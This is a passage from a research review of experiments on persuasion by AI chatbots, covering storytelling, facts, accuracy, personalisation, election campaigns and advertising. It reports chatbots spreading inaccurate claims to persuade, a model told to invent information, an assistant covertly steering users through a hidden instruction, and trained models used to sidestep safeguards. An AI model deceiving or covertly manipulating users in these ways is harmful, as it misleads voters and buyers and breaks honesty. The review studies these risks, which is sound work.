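| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal version had about the same effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives. The conservative version had a clear effect only on people who were already conservative. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's own leaning. It may also matter that both events were protests by the left. A conservative account of a different kind of event might have worked better.

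The effect of the default version is the most troubling result, because nobody had asked for a slant, but it is also the least certain. When the researchers split readers by ideology, they found no detectable effect in any of the three groups, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. A comparison with Wikipedia shows that the two accounts lead to different opinions, but not which is closer to neutral. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame other events, including anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way, but they did not test how those summaries affected readers.

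### Storytelling as one of eight strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues made the most direct comparison of stories and facts in three experiments, where chatbots argued for political positions in conversations with British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the information instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence.

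Conversations moved opinions by 8.34 points with the basic instruction and 10.60 points with the information instruction, compared with a control group. The storytelling instruction had an effect of about 8.3 points, 0.02 points below the basic instruction, according to the paper's supplement. If the same held for the town with the late bus, a storytelling chatbot would raise average support from 50 to about 58, and one that used facts would raise it to almost 61.

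| Instruction | Difference from the basic instruction, in points | Checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information: give facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from the UK Parliament | 1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | 12.0 |
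| Basic: be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's values | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views first | −1.53 (−1.96 to −1.10) | 2.4 |

*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

The storytelling estimate is precise enough to rule out an average advantage of more than about half a point over the basic instruction. The four sets of conversations behind it gave estimates from −0.80 to 0.75, none clearly different from zero. The lowest came from the third experiment, which used the newest models, so there is no sign that better models made storytelling a better strategy. But those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may tell better stories.

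The comparison is between chatbots given different instructions, so it is looser than one between a story and a list of facts. Storytelling chatbots also made factual claims, and nothing prevented the others from mentioning a person's experience. GPT-4o's ratings of 1,000 of the conversations indicated that chatbots generally used the strategy they had been given, but nobody checked those ratings against human judgement. A dull or clumsy story could also have counted as storytelling.

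Deep canvassing did worst, though chatbots instructed to use it still moved opinions by nearly 7 points. Human canvassers have used a version of it, in which both sides share personal stories, to reduce prejudice for months afterward. The technique evidently does not have the same advantage when a chatbot uses it.

### Information density

The most persuasive instructions were mostly those that led the chatbot to make many checkable claims. Across all the instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasive effect (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of these claims information density, and estimate that it explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the chatbot versions they tested. People's reports of how much they had learned followed the same pattern.

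The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or stay closer to the subject, so we cannot be sure that the claims themselves persuaded people. Norms are an exception to the pattern. In the third experiment, chatbots that described what other people thought made 12 claims per conversation but were no more persuasive as a result.

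In the third experiment, storytelling chatbots made 2.6 more claims per conversation than those with the basic instruction. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have made them about 0.8 points more persuasive, but they were 0.8 points less persuasive. The interval around that result just includes zero, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, claims inside a story may persuade less than the same number of claims in an argument. That would fit the finding that people process facts less thoroughly when a story contains them.

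The information instruction did not make chatbots more persuasive in a later experiment, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Conversations with more explicit evidence and numbers did not change opinions more either, though this finding is only a correlation. Chatbots given a plain instruction often combined factual claims with appeals to moral values, so they may already have been using enough facts.

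Information also seems to matter less for actions than for attitudes. In petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that the information instruction increased support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but did not increase signing more than the others did. In the second experiment, it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies. Storytelling was not one of the eight, so the result does not show whether a story would be better at getting people to act.

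In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, chatbots argued for candidates with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, and became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Removing facts doesn't test the effect of adding a good story, so the result is evidence that facts persuade but not evidence against stories. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, contrasts this use of facts with the usual practice of campaigns, which rely on fear, anger, hope and solidarity. In the studies it describes, chatbots persuaded best when they discussed the evidence calmly and acknowledged people's concerns.

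Chatbots can produce many relevant facts in seconds, which few people can do, and this may give them an advantage over human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, from June 2026, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and canvassers. This result alone does not show whether facts, stories or speed made the difference.

### The cost in accuracy

Chatbots that made more claims were more often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of the model with web search rated each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. For a sample of 198 messages, these ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

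The third experiment shows what happened when they told four models to use facts:

| Model | Persuasive effect in points: other instructions → information | Claims rated accurate: other instructions → information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

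Under the information instruction, every model became more persuasive and less accurate. But models that made more claims were not always more persuasive. Grok-3 made the most, about 35 per conversation, and most of them were inaccurate, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made 22.

False claims may be a side effect of making many claims quickly, or they may help to persuade. The researchers tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1-405B, to make up information. It was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts, and if anything slightly less. This suggests that the false claims are a side effect, but the test was weak because the instruction to deceive reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the experiments, versions that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

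Training a model to persuade led to a similar trade-off. For some chatbots, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that one. Among models that anyone can download, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It also made a small model, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore use such a model to avoid the large AI companies' safeguards without losing much persuasive power.

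Hackenburg and colleagues also picked the 500 conversations that they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions used. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

These figures understate how much a storytelling chatbot may deceive people. If a chatbot says its mother waited nine hours in an emergency room, a fact-checker has nothing to look up, so a count of inaccurate facts will mostly miss such inventions.

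### Personalisation

A chatbot given details about a person can tailor its arguments to them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. They gave the chatbot the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such details, or used the details to choose between possible replies. In some versions, the details also covered age, education, party and trust in AI.

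Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5 points. No single personalisation method added more than one point. The gain is probably real and, though small, could matter in a close election, but telling the chatbot to use facts added about five times as much.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring messages or using conversation. In May 2024, GPT-4 argued against the views of Americans on immigration (1,862 people) or on the role of teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). One group read a single general message, and another read a message adapted to their traits and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly, and a fourth had a conversation in which it asked questions to help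 them find their own reasons to change their minds. All four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points.

Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more between approaches. A gain of 0.43 points would have been far too small for them to detect, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Both tested arguments rather than stories. Personalisation may help a story more than an argument, because readers can recognise their own job or street in it. The results for personalised stories about satellite security are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because participants also helped write the stories.

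The stories people tell a chatbot may matter too. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a statement written by one. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's position shifted towards theirs. A change on either side was most likely in exchanges where people told stories from their own lives. People may tell such stories when they are already rethinking their position, so this does not show that telling them changes minds. But it suggests one reason canvassers ask voters for stories, and why a chatbot that only tells its own might miss a chance to persuade.

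### Conversation, fixed text and the month after

In the same experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some people read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of talking to a chatbot. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 points more.

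Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but the two results may conflict less than they seem to. If a conversation is about 40% more persuasive than a text, it would add only a little over one point to a 3-point effect, and their experiments could easily have missed a difference that small.

A month after the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again.

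| What people received | Effect immediately, in points | Effect after a month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o, ten selected issues | 8.8 | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) |
| Fixed message, same issues | 6.1 | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, a broader set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) |

*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

The conversations kept 36% to 42% of their effect, which is a lot for a chat of about nine minutes. But the fixed message kept about half of its effect, and after a month the two effects were almost equal. The advantage of conversation seems to have been mostly temporary, although the intervals are wide enough to allow for a lasting difference of a point or two. For a campaign with a month to go before the vote, a short text may be more useful than a conversation if it reaches many more people.

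### Why facts have done better

The simplest explanation, and the one with the most support, is that facts tell people something they did not know. Most of the 707 issues in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were questions of policy, and a single person's experience is weak evidence about what a whole country should do. More informative instructions produced larger effects, and chatbots that could not use facts became less persuasive. Neither result explains why human stories have a small average advantage over facts in other research.

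Part of the answer may be that people knew they were talking to a machine. The consent form warned them that they might talk to an AI model, so when the chatbot shared a "personal experience", they had reason to think it was made up. In tests with written stories, readers who believed AI was the author ended up with beliefs further from those in the story than other readers did. Some readers in the school-zone experiment were also upset to learn that AI had written the stories, especially readers who had read about people's experiences. But no one has yet compared how the same storytelling conversation affects people who know they are talking to a machine and people who don't.

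A chatbot can avoid inventing personal experiences by telling true stories about other people, such as a nurse who walks home in the dark. The storytelling instruction asked for both personal experiences and narratives, and the published results do not separate the two.

Conversation may also prevent people from becoming absorbed in a story, because they have to stop and reply every few sentences, often to raise an objection. Length is unlikely to be the problem, since nine minutes is enough for the short stories that have changed beliefs in psychology experiments. An experiment could easily test whether the interruptions matter by giving one group a complete story by a chatbot and another the same story in pieces, with replies in between, then asking both how absorbed they were. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

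The results may also depend on which attitudes are measured. Stories by human authors seem to work best against prejudice, and the AI-written stories about civic life and school zones were followed by warmer feelings towards people, or more respect for them, without clear effects on policy views. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about policies, so an experiment that measured both kinds of attitude after the same conversations could show whether storytelling has an effect that they did not measure.

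Finally, immediate measurements could miss a story's advantage if its effect fades more slowly. If an information-heavy conversation keeps 40% of its effect after a month, about 4 points remain, and a storytelling conversation would have to keep just over half of its effect to be ahead. In experiments with human authors, the average advantage of stories over other messages did not grow with time, so there is little reason to expect this. The persistence figures combine all eight strategies, so they don't show whether the effects of stories last longer. The researchers could check this in their existing data, because the people who answered again after a month had been randomly assigned to a strategy, although the group for each strategy would be fairly small.

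## From changed opinions to changed votes

A campaign needs votes, but much of a message's effect on opinions can disappear before election day. Velez and colleagues measured some of that loss in their eight-week field experiment, but they tested arguments, and no comparable experiment has tested stories. In the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns spent heavily on AI without any visible effect on the results.

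### The steps between a message and a vote

Suppose the campaign for the late bus uses a chatbot to text 10,000 voters. Only 200 reply, and 100 stay long enough to hear the case. Of these, 20 switch from no to yes. By voting day, 8 still hold their new view. After reading a leaflet from the other side, 2 of them switch back, and 4 of the remaining 6 vote.

These made-up numbers show how the losses multiply. In this example, doubling the number of people who hear the case would help the campaign as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness.

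People who support a policy may still vote against it because of what the ballot combines it with. If the ballot paper combines the late bus with a tax rise, some people who want the bus will vote no. In a council election, a resident who has come round to the late bus may still choose a candidate who opposes it, out of party loyalty or because of other issues.

Experiments that pay people to chat skip the early steps, and many stop at the change of mind.

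### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about subjects such as baseball. This raised the worry that a company could influence millions of users by changing its chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues tested a much subtler form of such influence.

They built their own chatbot platform, which ran on two commercial language models, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

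- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their existing view on universal basic income. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted.
- Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without that instruction.
- The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

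The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Opinion, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hypothetical ballot, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

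The covert effect on opinion was barely statistically significant by the researchers' test. The 1-point effect on the hypothetical ballot was not significant, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added a daily news story about the economy and a set of suggested questions, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Still, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. A more contentious subject would have offered fewer chances to persuade, since only 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion.

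People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further, which suggests that rarity was not the only problem. The covert passages may also have been too short. The models were able to persuade people in a separate test, where single open conversations moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

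The effect may also have faded quickly. Among people whose chats offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, it was about 0.10 standard deviations. But these people were not a random group, so something else about them could explain the difference.

Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the platform was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would risk losing customers, though during the eight weeks the covert group sent about as many messages as the others.

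A determined company could probably produce a larger effect than this, because the hidden instruction was deliberately restrained and the researchers had not trained the models to persuade. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they paid people to keep chatting. The effect would probably be smaller on an issue that dominates a campaign.

The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so we don't know how long either effect lasted. The best evidence is an earlier test on the same platform, in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

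### From percentages to votes

Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum on basic income. If 2% of them (200,000 people) have an open conversation with a persuasive chatbot, an effect of 21 points would produce 42,000 extra votes. In the experiments with British adults, roughly 40% of a conversation's effect on opinions remained after a month. If the same share of the extra votes lasted, about 17,000 would be left.

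Suppose instead that 3 million of the voters use an assistant with a hidden slant. An effect of 1 point would produce 30,000 votes, almost as many as the strong open effect, because so many more people use the assistant.

If everyone who switched would otherwise have voted no, 42,000 switches would change the margin by 84,000 votes, or 0.84 percentage points. That could decide a close referendum, but most referendums are decided by wider margins.

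The estimate of 42,000 depends on several assumptions, and the least realistic is about whom the chatbot persuades. In the experiment, it argued against whatever each person already believed. A yes campaign gains nothing by talking to people who already support basic income. If half of the 200,000 people already support it, the estimate falls to 21,000. It may fall further, because the open conversation moved opponents of basic income by only 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for supporters.

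The 2% is also a guess. People who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than most, and their minds may be harder to change. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a rival chatbot wins some of them back. The 21 points come from counting every neutral answer as a no, but on a real ballot some neutral people would have voted yes anyway or left the question blank. The 40% applies to opinion scores, so a small shift back could turn many of the new yes votes into neutral answers again.

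The estimate of 30,000 votes is much less certain. The confidence interval around the 1-point effect runs from a loss of 48,000 votes to a gain of 111,000. The estimate also assumes that ordinary users chat as often as people who were paid $4 a week to do so, and that their platform steers them towards economic topics. A one-sided assistant's arguments would again be wasted on people who already agreed. If a journalist or a rival company exposed the slant, users might leave or vote the other way out of anger.

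### What ordinary campaigning achieves

These effects need to be compared with those of existing campaign methods. In 2016, Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested presidential campaign advertisements in 59 randomised experiments. The ads had small effects on how people viewed the candidates, regardless of who sponsored the ads or who watched them. Velez and colleagues consider their covert effect, 0.05 points on a five-point scale, similar in size to the effects of the ads.

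Direct contact does no better near an election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and other campaign contact, and concluded that the best estimate of its persuasive effect in American general elections is zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters, or when contact came long before election day, though that early effect faded. The canvassers who reduced prejudice for months with personal stories may have had much better results because they were not trying to win votes for a candidate.

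Talking with a chatbot has a much larger effect on a person than watching an ad, and it may also be cheaper. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 with traditional methods. At those prices, 42,000 votes would cost roughly $2 million to $3.2 million with AI and $4.2 million without it. But if traditional contact has no average effect in a general election, spending another $100 on it would not win another vote. The $100 figure probably describes campaigns in favourable conditions, and the AI figure may be equally optimistic.

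### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026). That is more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, but only because campaigns spent at most about $60,000 then. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads that campaigns had made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the AI to viewers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

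*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat, was among the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people. He won his Senate race in Texas, but he might have won by more without the deepfakes, so his victory doesn't show that they had no effect.

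Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns giving a language model approved material and instructions for engaging people. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, used such a system despite being "personally pretty against AI". He hoped it would help voters feel heard.

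*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that reply rate, texting all 10 million voters in the referendum would produce only 170,000 replies, most of which would not lead to a long conversation.

Voters also went to chatbots on their own. About half of American adults use them, and *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that some chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. But people rarely discuss politics with them. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, were requests for advice on how to vote.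 Across all chatbots and a whole campaign, such requests could still come from many people.

### A phone call from an AI system

Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and his colleagues had AI callers argue with about 4,300 American adults. They recruited the participants in May and June 2025 and randomly assigned them to discuss either defence spending or aid to the poor. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, which appeared in the journal PNAS.

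The calls lasted two to three minutes. *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, reports that GPT-4o, using one of 14 synthetic voices, asked for each person's position and then gave several arguments against it. The researchers had told people beforehand that they would talk to an AI system, but the caller did not repeat this. On average, opinions moved towards the caller's side, and further on defence than on aid to the poor. Women changed their minds more than men did, but other differences between the groups might explain this, because the researchers could not randomly assign gender.

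The main purpose was to find out why earlier studies often found women less politically persuasive. Human speakers differ in both voice and choice of words, while the AI callers all followed the same instructions. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' summary, however, reports a penalty for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. This finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs another test.

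The calls contained arguments, not stories. If an AI caller told Rosa's story as its own, the caller's voice might matter more, because listeners would also be judging whether to believe the caller. Everyone in the experiment had signed up for it, so it also doesn't show how many voters would stay on the line with an unexpected AI caller.

### Why no large effect has appeared

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence. Experiments now support the part about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched AI against champion debaters and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive even when the experts had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of £1,000. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional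 canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

Tadepalli accepts these results but argues that AI persuasion has not appeared outside the laboratory. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads and did badly. If the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have done little better. When OpenAI first reported on five operations that used its models, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli argues that the laboratory results differ because people in experiments volunteer their attention and are willing to listen, while everyone else can scroll past.

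The attention argument is strong, and the field experiment supports it. The evidence from the election is weaker. Ads have small effects whether or not AI generates them, so if these ads failed to change votes, that would be little evidence about whether conversations do. Polls can also miss by four points for many reasons, and a poll taken after an ad has changed people's minds already includes the change. An effect of 42,000 votes among 10 million would be 0.4 percentage points, too small to detect among errors of that size. The midterms therefore make a very large effect unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

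The two sides disagree less than it may seem. The researchers behind the large British experiments had already warned that people might not keep up long political discussions with a chatbot unless they were paid. Simon says it is easier to make a chatbot persuasive than to win someone's attention. The two sides still disagree about whether attention will stay scarce as people rely on chatbots for more of their daily lives.

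Campaigns could settle much of this by randomly choosing which precincts receive AI messages and comparing the official results. That would measure votes directly without breaking the secrecy of the ballot, but detecting an effect of half a percentage point would require a great many precincts.

### Could entertainment win the attention?

People avoid political chat but seek out stories, so a gripping serial in which Rosa's missed bus drives the plot could reach residents who would never answer a campaign's text. It could also cover the subject at far greater length than a sentence slipped into another conversation. Nobody has tested whether AI-written entertainment can change votes in this way.

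A serial's wider reach makes it attractive to a campaign. If it reached 30% of the 10 million voters, it would need to win over only 1.4% of its audience to gain 42,000 votes. The open conversation reached only 2% of voters, so it needed an effect 15 times as large to gain the same number.

The closest political evidence concerns podcasts with human hosts. Twenty-nine days before the 2024 election, Donald Trump appeared on the comedy podcast *Flagrant*, where the conversation began with fatherhood, family and fame. In *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?*, Much, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) analysed two surveys and 36,659 podcast episodes from 2024. They found that people's interest in masculine or feminine content, rather than their ideology, sorted them into audiences that heard different political messages on non-political shows. Entertainment can therefore expose people to political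 messages they did not seek out.

It is much less clear that podcasts changed young men's votes. Much and colleagues looked for a correlation between hearing conservative content and voting for Trump among young men, and concluded that podcasts seemed to account for only a small part of the shift. Young men who already leaned towards Trump may also have preferred those shows. Celebrity interviews also differ from stories about everyday events such as missing a bus, so the finding may not apply to such stories.

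Even a popular serial could fail at a later step. In field experiments with films, radio dramas and podcasts, the average effect on opinions and behaviour was small and could have been zero. AI also makes entertainment cheaper for everyone to produce, so a campaign's serial would compete with a growing supply of stories made only to entertain. If the political message made Rosa's story duller, readers would stop reading before the message had any effect.

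A useful experiment would offer an AI-written serial to a large number of people without paying them to read it. Half would get a version whose events favour the late bus, and half would get a version with the same characters but a different problem. The researchers could measure how many people in each group kept reading, and compare the opinions of everyone offered the serial, including those who never opened it.

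## How AI stories and sales talk affect purchases

Chatbots can strongly influence which product people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), chatbots helped people choose a book. When the chatbots promoted certain books, 61.2% of people chose one of them, compared with 26.8% when the chatbots only listed such books first. The chatbots mostly praised the promoted books and played down the others, which is sales talk rather than storytelling. Research on stories in advertising is older, and much of it measured whether people liked a brand or said they would buy it, not whether they bought it.

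### What a story does for a product

Suppose a shop sells a small rechargeable torch. Its web page could list the brightness and battery life. It could also tell a story in which Rosa switches on the torch at the river road, and a van driver sees her and slows down. Readers who walk home late can picture themselves using it. Some will recognise their own lives in Rosa's and feel that the torch is for people like them. They may also come to associate it with getting home safely, and so value it for more than its brightness and battery life.

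*Narrative Processing* (Escalas, 2004) reports an experiment on the link between a product and a buyer's sense of identity. The theory is that people make sense of their experiences by fitting them into stories, so when an ad tells a story, they compare it with stories they remember. The brand can then become part of how they see themselves. In the experiment, people who processed a story ad this way tended to feel more connected to the brand, and those who felt more connected tended to like it more and have stronger intentions to act. These are correlations, so people who already liked the brand may have found it easier to relate the ad to their own lives.

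Another 2004 article by Escalas is about ads that encourage people to imagine using a product. People usually imagine a short story in which they are the main character. Escalas applies Green and Brock's transportation theory to these ads and proposes that absorption in the imagined story improves people's opinion of the ad and the brand, partly because they think less critically. In other research, though, absorption explained little of the advantage of stories. If stories do make buyers less critical, they should help a mediocre product more than a good one.

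Stories may be most useful for products that are hard to tell apart, such as dragon fruit, because a story can distinguish one grower's fruit from another's. *Effectiveness of Storytelling in Agricultural Marketing* (Yueh and Zheng, 2019) describes a story that a Taiwanese city's agricultural bureau published about a dragon fruit farmer, Mr. Chung. He had retired to look after a child with a rare disease, lost his pension and took up safe growing methods for the child's sake. His business eventually reached Canada and Dubai.

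Yueh and Zheng developed a 13-item questionnaire to measure the effect of such stories. It covers how people process the story, what they feel, what they think of the brand and whether they intend to buy. The answers fitted a model in which each of these leads to the next, but a survey cannot show that one causes another, and this one did not measure whether people went on to buy.

### Thrift-shop objects with invented pasts

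The Significant Objects project is better evidence in one respect, because people spent their own money. In 2009 the journalist Rob Walker and the writer Josh Glenn bought 100 cheap objects from thrift shops and garage sales and asked authors such as Colson Whitehead and Jonathan Lethem to invent a story about each. They auctioned each object on eBay with its story, credited to its author, in place of a description, and took care that nobody would mistake the story for fact.

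The objects cost $128.74 in total and sold for $3,612.51, an increase of 2,706% (Walker and Glenn, 2009, *And then there were none…*). The average object cost $1.29 and sold for about $36.

This experiment had no control group, although Walker and Glenn called it controlled. They describe no auctions of similar objects without stories, so we don't know what the objects would have fetched on eBay without them. Thrift-shop prices are a poor substitute, because a collector searching eBay may pay $10 for a shot glass that a local shop could only sell for $1. Auction prices also reflect the keenest bidders, so only two people needed to want a red wooden mallet badly for it to sell for $71.

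The bidders were also buying more than an object with a story, because the winner received a printout of a new work by a named author and the author received the proceeds. A reader commenting on the results suggested that people were bidding to support writers they admired. Significant Objects' *Press Clippings* quotes Walker as saying that the objects could become more valuable as the project became better known. He also told the Chicago Tribune that the project was not a rigorous study.

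The project ran two more series of about 50 stories each and gave the proceeds to educational charities. The objects sold for an average of about $45 in one series and $35 in the other, much the same as before. The similar prices could mean that bidders cared mainly about the stories, or that they were as happy to support a charity as a writer.

A language model could write a story for every object in a thrift shop, but how well the stories worked would depend on why bidders pay. If they paid because a mallet now had an interesting past, an AI-written story might work nearly as well. It would not if they paid because Colson Whitehead wrote the story. Shops that invent a retiring craftsman don't need a famous author because they present the story as true, but their buyers are paying for a history that the product does not have.

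### Ads made by AI

People sometimes prefer ads made by AI to ads made by humans. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 800 Americans two ads for a fictional phone, one made by AI and one by humans, without saying which was which. 59.1% chose the AI ad as the one they preferred.

How often people chose the AI ad depended on the kind of appeal. They chose it 63.0% of the time when both ads relied on experts, 62.5% when both stressed the phone's popularity, and 59.5% with a rational appeal to the phone's features. When both ads urged people to hurry because the offer was limited, they chose the AI ad 51.5% of the time, which is no clear advantage.

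The study had many participants but only one pair of ads for each kind of appeal, so a single attractive picture could have decided a quarter of the results. The researchers also generated text with three language models and picked the version they liked best. Meguellati and colleagues credit the AI ads with telling a better story about the phone, but they did not measure how absorbed people were or compare ads with and without a story. Participants could not buy the phone, so the study measured preference rather than purchases.

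An earlier experiment in the same paper tested personalisation. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line ads for people who score high on openness to new experience or on neuroticism, a tendency to worry. People high in openness who read the ad written for them rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for other people who read it. The ad for people high in neuroticism showed no such benefit. When 400 people chose among four ads, the two written by AI received 51% of the choices and the two written by humans received 49%.

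The evidence on video is even thinner. Shitova, Kabalska and colleagues (2026), in *Minds Versus Codes*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 20 students as they watched ads. Emotional responses to the AI-generated ads were at least as strong as those to the human-made ones. The sample is too small to support conclusions about shoppers in general, but the result is a reason to run a larger study.

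### Telling people that AI made the ad

After choosing an ad, the 800 participants guessed which one AI had made, and 58.4% were right. Of those who guessed correctly, 50.3% had preferred the AI ad, compared with 71.5% of those who guessed wrongly. Meguellati and colleagues call this difference of 21.2 percentage points a detection penalty. But they did not tell a random subset of participants which ad AI had made, so people may have disliked an ad because it looked like AI, or they may have guessed that AI had made the ad they disliked.

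The paper also concludes that AI ads beat human ads even among people who recognised them. But the people who guessed correctly were almost evenly split, with 235 (50.3%) having chosen the AI ad and 232 the human one. The paper compares that 50.3% with the 40.9% of all participants who preferred the human ad, which is a different group.

In *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, Le, Khan and colleagues (2026) found across several studies that people liked an AI-generated ad more, and considered the process of making it more credible, if they thought the ad explained AI's role clearly. The effect was stronger when the ad carried a sign that it complied with regulations. This suggests that a specific explanation is better than a vague one, but it doesn't show that disclosing AI use helps an advertiser. The finding also concerns attitudes to the ad, and people can dislike an ad and still buy the product.

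### Choosing a book with a chatbot

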